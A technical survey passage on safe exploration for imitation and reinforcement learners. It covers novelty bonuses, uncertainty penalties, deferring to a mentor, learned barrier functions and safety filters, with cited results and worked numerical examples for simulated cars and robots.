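In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) varied the learned reward while keeping the rest of the learner mostly the same. They trained a small simulated car to drive through a maze to a goal. The demonstrations contained only states, not actions, and some of the demonstrated paths ran through places where walls now stood, so a learner that copied those paths exactly would have hit a wall.

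The experiments covered three adversarial methods: GAIL; AIRL, a related method that computes its reward differently; and MPAIL, which plans ahead with a model. Each method ran once with its ordinary reward and once with a reward constrained to act like a safety limit, becoming stricter as the car nears a state that the reward scores as unsafe. None of the versions had a novelty bonus.

During training, the ordinary GAIL learner never managed to imitate the expert and kept running up violations. With the constrained reward, the rate of violations fell as learning progressed, and it ended lower than with the ordinary reward for both GAIL and MPAIL. The two versions of AIRL did about equally well. Vishwakarma and colleagues show the comparison as curves, without totals. They do give collision counts for the finished policies, in a maze with a new wall and on a real robot:

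| Method | New maze, ordinary reward | New maze, constrained reward | Real robot, ordinary reward | Real robot, constrained reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 20.5% | 0% | 10 of 20 trials | 0 of 20 trials |
| AIRL | 0% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MPAIL | 12.3% | 0% | 6 of 20 trials | 0 of 20 trials |

GAIL's 20.5% has a standard deviation of 25.4 points over five training runs, so some runs were far worse than others. The real robot had learned in simulation, so even these collisions happened after training.

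Comparing GAIL and AIRL is informative because both train their policies with the same algorithm and neither has an explicit safety constraint. Vishwakarma and colleagues attribute AIRL's clean record to the structure of its reward. In this version of GAIL the reward is log D, where D is below 1 and approaches 1 for expert-like behaviour, so the reward is negative at every step. If a collision ends the episode, a learner that can't yet imitate well could get a higher total reward by crashing early. AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, so it doesn't always favour a short episode. This explanation is a guess, but it shows that a learned reward can create an incentive to crash without assigning a high value to any particular place.

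Avoiding collisions is also easier for a robot that achieves little. On the real robot, GAIL with the constrained reward had no collisions but reached the goal in only 1 of 20 trials, while MPAIL with the constrained reward reached it in 13. In simulation, ordinary MPAIL earned the highest task reward despite its collisions.

Two other recent methods also aim to keep a learner safe where the demonstrations give no guidance. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) penalises states that look unlike the demonstrated ones. *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) uses networks that predict failures to check a robot's actions before it takes them. These networks are trained in simulation, because a real robot would otherwise have to fail to provide the training examples.

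### Does curiosity lead to danger or away from it?

Unfamiliar states tend to be more dangerous for an imitator. In HG-DAgger, the learner is a group of networks, and the program records how much their outputs differ each time the human takes over. Kelly and colleagues used these records to set a threshold for "doubt", then started simulated cars in states on either side of it. The learner collided about once every 1,650 metres from low-doubt states and about once every 130 metres from high-doubt states. It also left the road 20 times as often from high-doubt states.

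A novelty bonus based on disagreement would probably favour the high-doubt states, though doubt here is disagreement about which action to take, while the usual bonus measures disagreement about what will happen next. The learner would also improve in those states as it gathered data there, so the twelvefold difference in collisions doesn't predict what a bonus would do over a whole training run.

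More direct evidence on the bonus comes from "dancing with skulls", the tendency of RND agents to seek out risky situations in Montezuma's Revenge. Burda and colleagues often saw this once an agent had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get. The agent jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Agents behaved similarly in Pitfall!, another game. In a recording of one episode of Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus spiked when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy and when it lost a life.

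This observation did not include counts, and the agent was learning from the game's score, not from demonstrations. Other evidence points in the opposite direction. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 54 games and simulations with prediction error as their only reward, and found that the agents avoided dying. Death sends the player back to the start of the game, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well, so returning there earns little reward. In Breakout, for example, losing the last life restores the familiar wall of bricks, while staying alive lets the agent see more unusual arrangements.

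The two findings are compatible. A curious agent may gain by being close to danger and lose by dying. Whether it takes a risk depends on how much novelty it stands to lose, and that depends on how the designer treats the end of a game. In both studies, the total bonus that the agent tries to maximise can continue past a game over. (Burda and colleagues used this setting for most of the RND experiments because it led to more exploration.)

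Suppose an agent can expect a future bonus of 10 from where it stands and 6 from the start of the game. Jumping kills the agent half the time but raises its expected bonus to 16 if it survives. If the bonus stops at death, jumping is worth 0.5 × 16 = 8, which is less than 10, so the agent stays put. If the agent restarts after death and keeps collecting the bonus, jumping is worth 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 6 = 11, so it jumps even though dying would lower its expected bonus from 10 to 6.

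The protective effect also depends on the car returning to a familiar place after a crash. If every episode begins on a different road, a crash leads to something new, so the bonus discourages crashes less. In a real crash, the bonus can even reward the outcome, because a car that slides into a ditch and stays there for a while is in a very unfamiliar state, and the bonus doesn't account for damage.

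### A theorem about agents that never stop exploring

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent's exploration eventually destroys or disables it. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in any environment a computer could simulate, including ones with random outcomes, its expected future reward converges with probability 1 to the best it could get from its current position. Even an agent trapped in a pit meets this standard, since no policy would do better from there.

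The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. Under its assumptions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent no longer keeps meeting a recognisable situation in which some fixed plan would bring the event about with at least some minimum probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world nearly always has some way to destroy itself.

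The proof starts by showing that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has carried out some plan, such as driving at the barrier, exactly n times, and never does so again. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which attempt n + 1 brings maximal reward forever. Nothing in the agent's experience rules this out, so an agent that is optimal in every environment can't stop at n attempts. The argument works for every n, so the agent must try the plan infinitely often. (If it were already getting nearly maximal reward, the imagined heaven would offer nothing better and the agent could stop, which is why the proof needs the assumption.)

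If each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With ε at 1%, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most about 0.7%. A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers agents that are optimal only on average over time.

The theorem gives no crash rate, and it doesn't apply to most imitators, because they aim to match an expert rather than to be optimal in every possible world, and their training eventually stops. Guarantees like MobILE's avoid the problem by assuming that every episode starts afresh, so a crash spoils at most one episode. That assumption is reasonable in a simulator but not for a company's only car. The theorem is a warning mainly for designers who want a bonus that never lets the learner rule out an untested option.

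An agent that weighs the benefits of exploring against the reward it might give up can stop exploring in time. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always earns 0.5 per step. The alternative either earns nothing forever, with probability one half, or starts to earn 1 per step at some unknown time. At the start, testing the alternative once raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if a test at step 100 still earns nothing, the chance that the alternative will ever earn anything falls to 1 in 103. Another test would then be worth at most 0.46, so the agent always takes the safe action from then on, which avoids further risk but may miss a better reward. Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent that leaves all exploration to a mentor and aims only to do at least as well as the mentor in the long run.

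### Measuring the effect of the bonus

The MobILE and ILDE papers compare learners with and without a novelty bonus, but they report performance rather than hazard counts. Vishwakarma and colleagues counted hazards in a learner that had no bonus. Measuring how much danger a novelty bonus adds would require an experiment that varies the bonus and counts hazards in the same imitation learner.

A simulator with a program as the expert would make it possible to separate all three causes. The program can name the right action in any state, so the designer can build an imitation reward that is correct everywhere, including on the verge. Training the same learner with each reward, with and without a bonus, gives four groups:

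| | No bonus (λ = 0) | With a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reward | Crashes from the learner's own errors | Adds crashes due to the bonus |
| Learned reward | Adds crashes due to the faulty reward | Adds both, and any effect of the two together |

All four groups would use the same demonstrations and the same number of training steps. A fifth group should receive a constant bonus of the same average size, to separate the effect of novelty from the incentive to prolong episodes. The simulator should record every crash and road departure during training, both per step and per episode, since a learner that crashes early has less time to crash again. No guardian should intervene. After a crash, some runs should return the car to a familiar start and others should place it somewhere new, to test whether curiosity protects the learner only when it restarts somewhere familiar.

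The experiment would need far more crashes than the real-car tests of HG-DAgger produced. If crashes were independent, about 24 in the group without a bonus would give an 80% chance of detecting that a bonus doubles the crash rate, and about 430 would give the same chance of detecting a 20% increase. Crashes within one training run are not independent, because the same flawed policy may cause many of them, so the experiment would also need many separate runs.

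An experiment should test both types of bonus at several weights. The extra crashes should mostly fade during training with a visit-based bonus, but continue with a demonstration-based bonus large enough to outweigh the imitation reward.

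## Can uncertainty trigger caution instead of a reward?

A designer can turn a novelty bonus into a penalty by changing its sign. MobILE rewards its learner for reaching states where its models disagree. Some other imitation methods penalize the learner for disagreement or prediction error, which pushes it back towards the demonstrations. Others use the same signal to request help.

Suppose five policies, each cloned from a different random sample of the recorded drives, estimate the probability that the human would steer left. In the lane, their estimates are 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98, with a variance of 0.0008. On the verge, which appears in no recording, they are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with a variance of 0.08. A bonus of ten times the variance adds 0.8 to the reward for each step on the verge, and a penalty of the same size subtracts 0.8. In the lane, the bonus or penalty is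 0.008. The variance shows that data are scarce on the verge, but not whether the verge is dangerous.

### Penalties for leaving the demonstrations

Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, reversed the sign of RND. Their method, RED, trains a network to reproduce the output of a fixed random network on the expert's state-action pairs only. The network then stops learning, and its squared error L sets the learner's reward:

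r(s,a) = exp(−σ·L(s,a))

With σ = 1, an error of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.90 and an error of 2 gives a reward of 0.14. The penalty for unfamiliar states doesn't fade with repeated visits.

Wang and colleagues tested RED on a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles on a three-lane track, using one human demonstration. Over five runs, RED's car covered an average of 4,825 of the track's 7,485 distance units without a collision. A cloned policy covered 1,033 and GAIL 795. RED gave almost no reward for collisions and near-collisions because the demonstration contained none. However, RED's learner also received a penalty for ending an episode far from the demonstration, which may explain part of its lead.

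RED guides a learner poorly when the learner starts far from the expert. On two of five simulated control tasks, RED needed to start from a cloned policy, while GAIL could start from a random one. Wang and colleagues suggest that GAIL's changing reward gives the learner more incentive to explore. Another possible reason is that errors of 10 and 20 both earn almost no reward under RED's formula, so the learner gets hardly any credit for moving closer to the expert. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that RED also does worse with sparse demonstrations. A later variant, in *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025), models the learner's behaviour as well as the expert's, partly to encourage exploration early in training.

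*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, or DRIL (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020), uses an ensemble of cloned policies like the five above. It sets a threshold near the top of the range of the ensemble's variances on the demonstrations. The learner gets a reward of 1 at each step where the variance is at or below the threshold and −1 where it is above.

DRIL also keeps training the learner to copy the expert's actions, because the penalty depends on whether the expert ever did something, not on how often. If a driver pulled into a lay-by on 10% of laps, then with enough recordings the cloned policies would all learn that frequency and agree, so a learner that pulled in on every lap would incur little or no penalty. The copying term corrects this by training the learner to pull in about as often as the driver did.

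In theory, DRIL can prevent cloning's compounding errors. Its extra loss over T steps is at most 3uκεT, where ε is the optimisation error and u is the loss from one mistake, as in DAgger's guarantee. The factor κ is small if the ensemble disagrees clearly everywhere the expert didn't go. In a three-state example where cloning's extra loss can reach T²ε, each policy's estimate in the unvisited state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The variance is therefore 1/12, which makes κ about 12 for any T. With u = 1 and T = 1,000, the bound is 36,000ε, compared with 1,000,000ε for cloning. The proof assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that training comes close to the best solution.

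On six Atari games, DRIL beat cloning in most cases and often matched the expert with a few demonstrations. On six control tasks, it did about as well as cloning, except on a walking task, where it did better.

A retest on a car-racing game was less encouraging. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, trained learners from camera-like images. They used demonstrations from two experts that scored about 900, one with actions clipped to the allowed range and one whose actions always fell within it. The table shows the better average score from two types of learner, when each drew its actions at random from its policy instead of always taking the policy's average action:

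| Demonstrations | Cloning | DRIL at its peak | DRIL at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, clipped expert | 216 | 348 | 143 |
| 1, bounded expert | 161 | 341 | 184 |
| 20, clipped expert | 758 | 802 | 241 |
| 20, bounded expert | 794 | 738 | 267 |

The peak figures come from the point in training when the true game score was highest, which an imitator couldn't identify without access to that score. By the end of training, DRIL was far behind cloning with 20 demonstrations. Each configuration had only one training run, so small differences mean little, but the decline occurred with both experts and both types of learner.

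With one type of learner, the disagreement usually stayed below the threshold even when the car was doing badly or had left the track, so the reward stayed at 1. One reason may be that this version's measure of disagreement grows with the square of the learner's action. Halving the steering and acceleration cuts it to a quarter, and it is zero when the car does nothing, wherever the car is. Petrazzini and Antonelo also tried larger ensembles and other forms of the reward, but the decline remained.

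### SafeQIL

Papadopoulos and Vouros apply the penalty to a learner that does receive a task reward but can't observe safety costs. Their method, SafeQIL, trains a discriminator to estimate the probability φ that a state belongs with the demonstrated ones. In effect, the learner's reward at each step is

φ·r_task + (1 − φ)·log φ

If the task reward is 1, a state with φ = 0.9 is worth 0.89, one with φ = 0.5 is worth 0.15, and one with φ = 0.1 is worth −1.97. The learner can still raise its total by returning to familiar states, so one uncertain step doesn't rule out a whole route.

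SafeQIL also limits the value the learner assigns to unfamiliar states. For each state the learner visits, SafeQIL finds the most similar demonstrated state and estimates the value of the expert's action there. If the learner's value estimate in the unfamiliar state is higher, training pushes it down. Value estimates are least reliable where data are scarce, and an overestimate would draw the learner toward the unfamiliar state. The limit is soft, so some estimates can still exceed it.

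The tests used four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with safety costs: reaching a goal among hazards, circling within boundaries, pressing buttons and pushing a box. Each learner had 40 human demonstrations, all without safety costs. VICRL infers explicit limits from the demonstrations, and SAC is an ordinary reinforcement learning method that ignores safety. Each cell gives reward and then cost, averaged over three training runs:

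| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | GAIL | SAC | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Button | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL's safety cost was 30% to 92% lower than SAC's, but its average reward was negative on the button and push tasks. VICRL had a lower average cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, and on the circle task it earned almost the same reward with a fifth of the cost. The human had no safety costs and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three tasks. These results come from tests after training, so they don't include any violations during training.

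The evidence for the limit on values is weak. On the goal task, removing the limit lowered the average cost from 34 to 29, while the standard deviation rose from 3 to 14. The limit may make training more consistent, but three runs are too few to be sure.

### An imitator that defers when its models disagree

A penalty can steer a learner away from unfamiliar states, but the learner still needs guidance on what to do there, which a demonstrator can provide. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018) used disagreement among policies to help decide when a learner may act by itself. Later methods that hand control of a car or robot to a human work similarly.

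*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) turns this idea into an imitator with guarantees that hold even in a world that never restarts. The program keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator and weights each by how well it has predicted past actions. At each step, it considers only the models with enough weight, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the program asks the demonstrator to act instead.

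Suppose two models remain when the car reaches the gap in the barrier:

| | Go straight | Brake | Swerve | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | |
| Imitator | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |

The imitator never swerves by itself, because model A rules out swerving. If model A is right, the car goes straight on 87% of steps and brakes on 13%, including the steps where the demonstrator acts. More generally, if the program asks the demonstrator with probability θ and the true model is on the shortlist, no action can be more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator, so a smaller θ gives a tighter limit.

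A parameter α sets how much weight a model needs to stay on the shortlist. If the true model starts with weight w, it stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is 99% for w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001. While the true model is on the shortlist, anything that the demonstrator would never cause has zero probability under the imitator too. Events that are unlikely under the demonstrator also stay unlikely, but the bound falls only with a power of the logarithm of the event's probability, so it is too loose to be useful for ordinary rare accidents over a long run.

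This caution also handles events that have never happened before, a problem that a KL penalty does not solve. If the models on the shortlist predict different behaviour after such an event, the imitator asks the demonstrator for help.

The program asks less and less often, because the expected sum of θ³ over all time is finite:

Σ E[θ³] ≤ A·α⁻³·(24/w + 12)

where A is the number of actions. In practice, it may ask far less than the bound allows. Cohen and colleagues simulated an assistant at a travel agency that chose restaurant features for three fussy clients, with about half a million possible models of the person it was imitating. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left. If every model started with equal weight, the bound would be about 10⁵⁰.

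The guarantees require the true demonstrator to be among the models, which Cohen and colleagues accept is often unrealistic. The guarantees also depend on a good choice of α, which means estimating w without knowing which model is true. Someone must remain available indefinitely to answer queries, even if they are rare.

### Asking a mentor before an irreversible mistake

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need for help with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which without trying one, and it can't undo that choice. Neither a bonus nor a penalty for uncertainty helps, because both actions are equally uncertain.

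A mentor who knows the answer solves the problem only if the agent can work out when to ask. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, any agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty.

Their positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a program could learn if mistakes were harmless. It also assumes "local generalization", meaning that using the mentor's action from one state in another increases the risk of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two states. With L = 0.01, using an action from a state 0.5 away adds at most half a percentage point to that risk.

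The algorithm predicts the mentor's action in the current state, then checks whether the mentor has taken that action in an earlier state within distance ε of the current one. If not, it asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action. It also occasionally asks in familiar states, to improve its predictions. The agent never observes a reward and never needs to try a dangerous action to learn that it is dangerous.

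The guarantee balances the number of mistakes against their size. Let T be the planned number of steps and n the number of dimensions of the state. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) wrong predictions in familiar states. With ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), each adds a risk of at most L·T^(−2/(2n+2)). The total added risk is therefore of order

L·T^(−1/(2n+2))

which approaches zero as T grows. A catastrophe can spoil up to T steps, so Plaut and colleagues get a bound on lost reward of order L·T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The number of questions has the same exponent.

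Both go to zero per step, but very slowly when the state has many dimensions. Over a million steps, again ignoring constants, the agent would ask at about 3% of them with one dimension, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred. With ten dimensions, halving the rate takes about four million times as many steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that an initial set of demonstrations could reduce the number of questions.

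It also needs an exact measure of the distance between states, in effect a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Real detectors can be far less accurate, as with the racing car whose reward stayed positive off the track.

### What caution costs

A penalty for uncertainty can persist because it keeps the learner from collecting the data that would reduce the uncertainty. Suppose the expert always takes the left road at a fork, and the right road is just as safe but faster. A learner with a visit-based bonus tries the right road, collects data, and stops treating it as novel, whereas a penalized learner avoids that road and stays uncertain about it. If the penalty is measured against fixed demonstrations, even an accidental trip down the right road wouldn't reduce it, because the learner's own experience doesn't affect the penalty.

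Which sign is better depends mainly on the price of being wrong. Suppose the right road would save 1,000 minutes over the car's lifetime, but has probability p of causing damage worth D minutes. Trying it is worthwhile if

(1 − p)·1,000 > p·D

In a simulator where a crash wastes 10 minutes, an unfamiliar action is worth trying unless the chance of a crash is above 99%. In a real car, where the damage is equivalent to losing a million minutes, that chance has to be below 0.1%. It therefore makes sense to reward uncertainty in the simulator, but to penalise it or ask for help on the road.

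Asking a mentor avoids some of the loss, but the agent can learn only what the mentor does. Cohen and colleagues aim to match the demonstrator, and Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, who may not be the best driver available. If the mentor never takes the faster road, the agent can meet these guarantees without taking it either. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy in which an agent can do better than its mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and possible environments.

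The agent also inherits the mentor's errors. If the mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent that matches it perfectly has the same chance and still has no regret. The mentor must also answer before the agent has to act, which is harder for a car at speed than for a program that drafts emails. The ThriftyDAgger results suggest that an agent that asks only in unfamiliar states will miss some states where it needs help.

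### Optimism about the task, pessimism about safety

An agent can't be both optimistic and pessimistic with a single measure of uncertainty. A bonus of 3b and a penalty of 2b add up to a bonus of b. To be both, the agent needs separate estimates of how useful an option is and how dangerous it is. It can then rule out any option whose risk might be too high, and choose optimistically among the rest.

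Suppose the car may accept a crash risk of at most 1%:

| Option | Estimated value | Optimistic value | Estimated risk | Pessimistic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual line through the bend | 5 | 5.5 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Faster line within the lane | 5 | 7 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Cutting across the verge | 4 | 9 | 3% | 6% |

A purely optimistic learner would cut across the verge, but this one rules that out and tries the faster line, which may be an improvement. If the pessimistic estimate of the faster line's risk were 1.1%, the car would have to keep to its usual line. It could try the faster line later only if driving the usual line reduced its uncertainty about the faster line's risk.

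The learner therefore needs a safe policy to start from. Plaut and colleagues cite two earlier results in which an agent satisfies unknown safety limits without outside help. Both assume that the agent already knows a policy that meets the limits with some margin, periodically returns to a starting state, and observes safety costs. The margin matters because a policy exactly at the limit would fail a pessimistic test while any uncertainty remained.

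SafeQIL partly achieves this combination. Its underlying algorithm, SAC, rewards randomness in the learner's actions, which encourages exploration. SafeQIL includes that reward when it estimates future value from states that resemble the demonstrations, and omits it for other states. But it has no separate estimate of danger, so it can't distinguish a safe shortcut from a dangerous one if both are equally unlike the demonstrations.

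An ordinary imitator is in an even weaker position because it observes neither the task reward nor any measure of safety. The demonstrations may give it a reasonably safe starting policy, but a score for resemblance to the expert combines usefulness and safety in one number. For example, the human driver may have stayed off the verge because it was dangerous or just because it was slow.

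## Can limits learned from demonstrations keep exploration safe?

A penalty for unfamiliar states counteracts a novelty bonus everywhere, even where exploring would be harmless. A designer can instead keep the bonus and restrict where the agent can go, as with the car that could try a faster line through the bend but not cut across the verge. Setting that limit is hard because recordings of a good driver reveal little about where danger begins.

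### Filters and costs

A hard filter blocks an action before the agent takes it if the predicted risk is too high. A penalty lowers the reward for a risky action but leaves the agent free to take it.

Suppose the car can stay in its lane or cut across the verge:

| | Imitation reward | Novelty bonus (b) | Predicted crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Cut across the verge | 0.2 | 2.0 | 5% |

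With a bonus weight λ of 1 and a penalty of 20 times the risk, staying in the lane scores 1.08 and cutting across the verge scores 1.20, so the car cuts across. Raising the penalty multiplier to 23 keeps the car in its lane. But if the designer then doubles λ, the multiplier has to rise to about 62 to keep it there. A filter that blocks any action with a risk above 1% rules out the verge at every λ.

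A filter depends on an accurate risk estimate. If the program wrongly predicts a risk of 0.5% for the verge, the filter lets the car drive onto it. A novelty bonus makes such errors more likely to matter, because it draws the agent to places where the risk estimate is based on little data.

### What demonstrations leave out

Suppose the human driver never came within a metre of the crash barrier. The recordings would look the same whether danger begins at 90 centimetres or at 10. A limit at one metre is safe, but it stops the car from learning anything about the space closer to the barrier, and any looser limit is an extrapolation. More recordings of the same careful driver would hardly help, so the designer needs either an assumption about where danger begins or information from another source.

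### A boundary drawn from ordinary demonstrations

Vishwakarma and colleagues, whose constrained rewards reduced collisions in the maze experiments, rely on an assumption. Their method learns a barrier function h(s), which should be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In its simplest form, the score for a step from s to s′ is

q = h(s′) − h(s) + α·h(s)

where α is between 0 and 1, and a step respects the limit if q is at least zero. With α = 0.1, a car at h = 1 may move to a state with h = 0.9, then to one with 0.81, and after 20 steps h is still 0.12. The car can approach the boundary ever more slowly but can't cross it. If it is already outside, at h = −0.5, its next state must have an h of at least −0.45.

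In control theory, if h is correct and a suitable action always exists, a controller that follows this rule never leaves the safe region. The learned version doesn't meet those conditions. Training treats the expert's states as safe and the learner's as unsafe, although many of the learner's states may be harmless. It also limits how sharply h can change with distance, which extends the safe region to a margin around the demonstrations. This assumes that the expert kept some minimum distance from danger.

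The score q also acts as a reward, or as a cost in the version that plans ahead, so it doesn't block any action. If a step towards a wall had q = −0.4 and a bonus of 0.5, it would score higher than a familiar step worth zero. Even without a bonus, collisions continued throughout training, though the rate of violations fell. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that h can also be too strict, rejecting safe behaviour that a narrow set of demonstrations leaves out. They suggest combining the learned function with any limits the designer already knows by taking the lower value, but did not test this.

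### Adding deliberate failures

Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, use two kinds of demonstration for a simulated point that has to move around a block or through a narrow passage. Some demonstrations reach the goal. Others deliberately break the rules, for example by driving into an obstacle, to show the program where the danger is.

The program plans five steps ahead in a learned model and checks each plan in two ways. The predicted chance of breaking a constraint must be at most 20% at each step, and the plan must end in or near the safe set, which is the set of states on routes that have reached the goal. A network scores each state s with

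f(s) = max(1 if s is on a successful route and 0 otherwise, 0.3·f(s′))

where s′ is the next state. A state on a successful route therefore scores 1, a state one step away scores 0.3, and a state two steps away scores 0.09. Plans need a final score of at least 0.2, so they can end about one step away from a known route. If the agent reaches the goal by a slightly different route, the new states join the set and it can explore from there.

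This is a loose filter. If the risks at different steps are independent, three steps at the 20% limit carry a 49% chance of at least one violation.

The safe set can also become too restrictive. With fewer than 125 demonstrations, the agent never learned to get around the block, and with fewer than 50 it never got through the passage. In a harder version, where the agent controlled its acceleration instead of its velocity, it didn't learn reliably with any number of demonstrations tested. Each failed attempt added data that shrank the safe set. In one case the set was almost empty after 50 updates, and the agent stayed at the starting point.

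Quessy and colleagues' remedy, "optimistic forgetting", deletes the latest 25 episodes from the training data if the agent did poorly in them. This keeps the safe set open towards the goal. The agent could then learn to get around the block from 25 demonstrations, and it learned the harder version from 125. However, the poor episodes may be the ones that contain collisions, so deleting them could also remove evidence of danger. Quessy and colleagues report how well the agent did at the task but not how often it broke a constraint, so the effect of these deletions on safety is unknown.

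The variety of the demonstrations mattered as well as their number. Quessy and colleagues compared 200 demonstrations from hand-written controllers with 200 from an agent that had learned a range of behaviours without a teacher. Learning from the varied demonstrations was slower at first but produced a larger safe set after 50 training episodes. Half of the demonstrations in each group were deliberate violations. These are easy to collect in a simulator, but few owners would let a real car hit a barrier to collect them.

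### Learning about danger in a simulator

SafeMimic, the method of Bahety and colleagues, learns what is dangerous from a simulator and how to do a task from one video of a person. The video might show someone opening a drawer, putting an object inside and closing it. The program splits the video into segments with one goal each and converts the person's movements into movements for a wheeled robot with an arm. Copying those movements directly never completed any of the seven tasks, so the robot has to explore. Copying fails partly because the robot's arm and gripper work differently from a human's.

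It does so in these steps:

1. The program samples several movements at random around the human one.
2. Six types of failure count as unsafe: collisions of the arm, collisions of the base, reaching a joint limit, using too much force, losing grip and dropping an object. Separate networks estimate the risk of each type, and the highest estimate counts as the movement's risk.
3. The robot makes the movement with the lowest risk. If every sampled movement is above a threshold, it reverses its last movement and tries again.
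4. If about 50 actions lead nowhere, the robot goes back to the point where it grasped the object and tries a different grasp.

In one task, if the robot had held a saucepan as the person did, its arm would have touched the edge of the sink. The robot went back, gripped the pan from above and placed it successfully.

A person watched all the trials and flagged unsafe actions:

| | No safety check | With safety check |
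|---|---|---|
| Copying the human's movements | 13.4% of actions | 0.5% |
| Exploring around them | 14.2% | 0.6% |

Exploration added less than one percentage point to the rate of unsafe actions, and nearly all the danger was already present when the robot only copied. The check removed most of the danger both with and without exploration, while SafeMimic completed at least 40% of its attempts on every task. But at a rate of 0.6% per action, 100 actions would include at least one unsafe action about 45% of the time, if unsafe actions were independent.

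The check also blocked some harmless movements, so on some segments copying succeeded more often without it. The check covers only the types of failure that the designers listed and simulated, and reversing a movement can't retrieve a dropped object.

SafeMimic has no novelty bonus. A designer could add one by having the robot choose the most novel movement below the risk threshold instead of the safest. The filter would still apply, but the robot would probably take more actions close to the threshold, where errors in the risk estimate matter most.

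### A cautious policy to fall back on

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine a filter with a novelty bonus. Their method, SOOPER, starts from a cautious policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data, that is safe but not very good at the task. SOOPER is a reinforcement learning method, so the agent observes both a task reward and a safety cost. Before each action, the program checks whether

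(cost so far in this episode) + γ^t·Q(s,a) < d

where d is the budget for the episode and γ^t discounts later costs. Q(s,a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes this action and the cautious policy takes over immediately afterwards. It includes a penalty for disagreement among several learned models. If the total would reach the budget, the cautious policy acts instead.

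Suppose the budget is 10, the car has already incurred a cost of 4, and discounting is negligible. A new line through the bend has a predicted cost of 3 and an uncertainty penalty of 4. The total is 11, so the program blocks the new line. If more driving nearby reduces the penalty to 2, the total falls to 9 and the car may try it.

The same disagreement among models also gives the agent its novelty bonus. The bonus and the penalty don't cancel out, because the penalty affects which actions are permitted and the bonus affects the agent's preference among them. The bonus also helps loosen the limit, because it leads the agent to collect the data that shrink the penalty.

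The agent practises inside the learned model, where mistakes do no damage. A practice episode ends as soon as the check would hand control to the cautious policy, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would get from there. It therefore learns to stay within the limit whenever it can get more reward by keeping control.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected total cost stays within the budget in every training episode. They also prove that the agent's total shortfall against the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, provided the dynamics aren't too hard to learn. The proofs assume that:

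- the environment changes smoothly and its random noise follows a bell curve
- the program's uncertainty estimates are reliable
- the cautious policy really is safe

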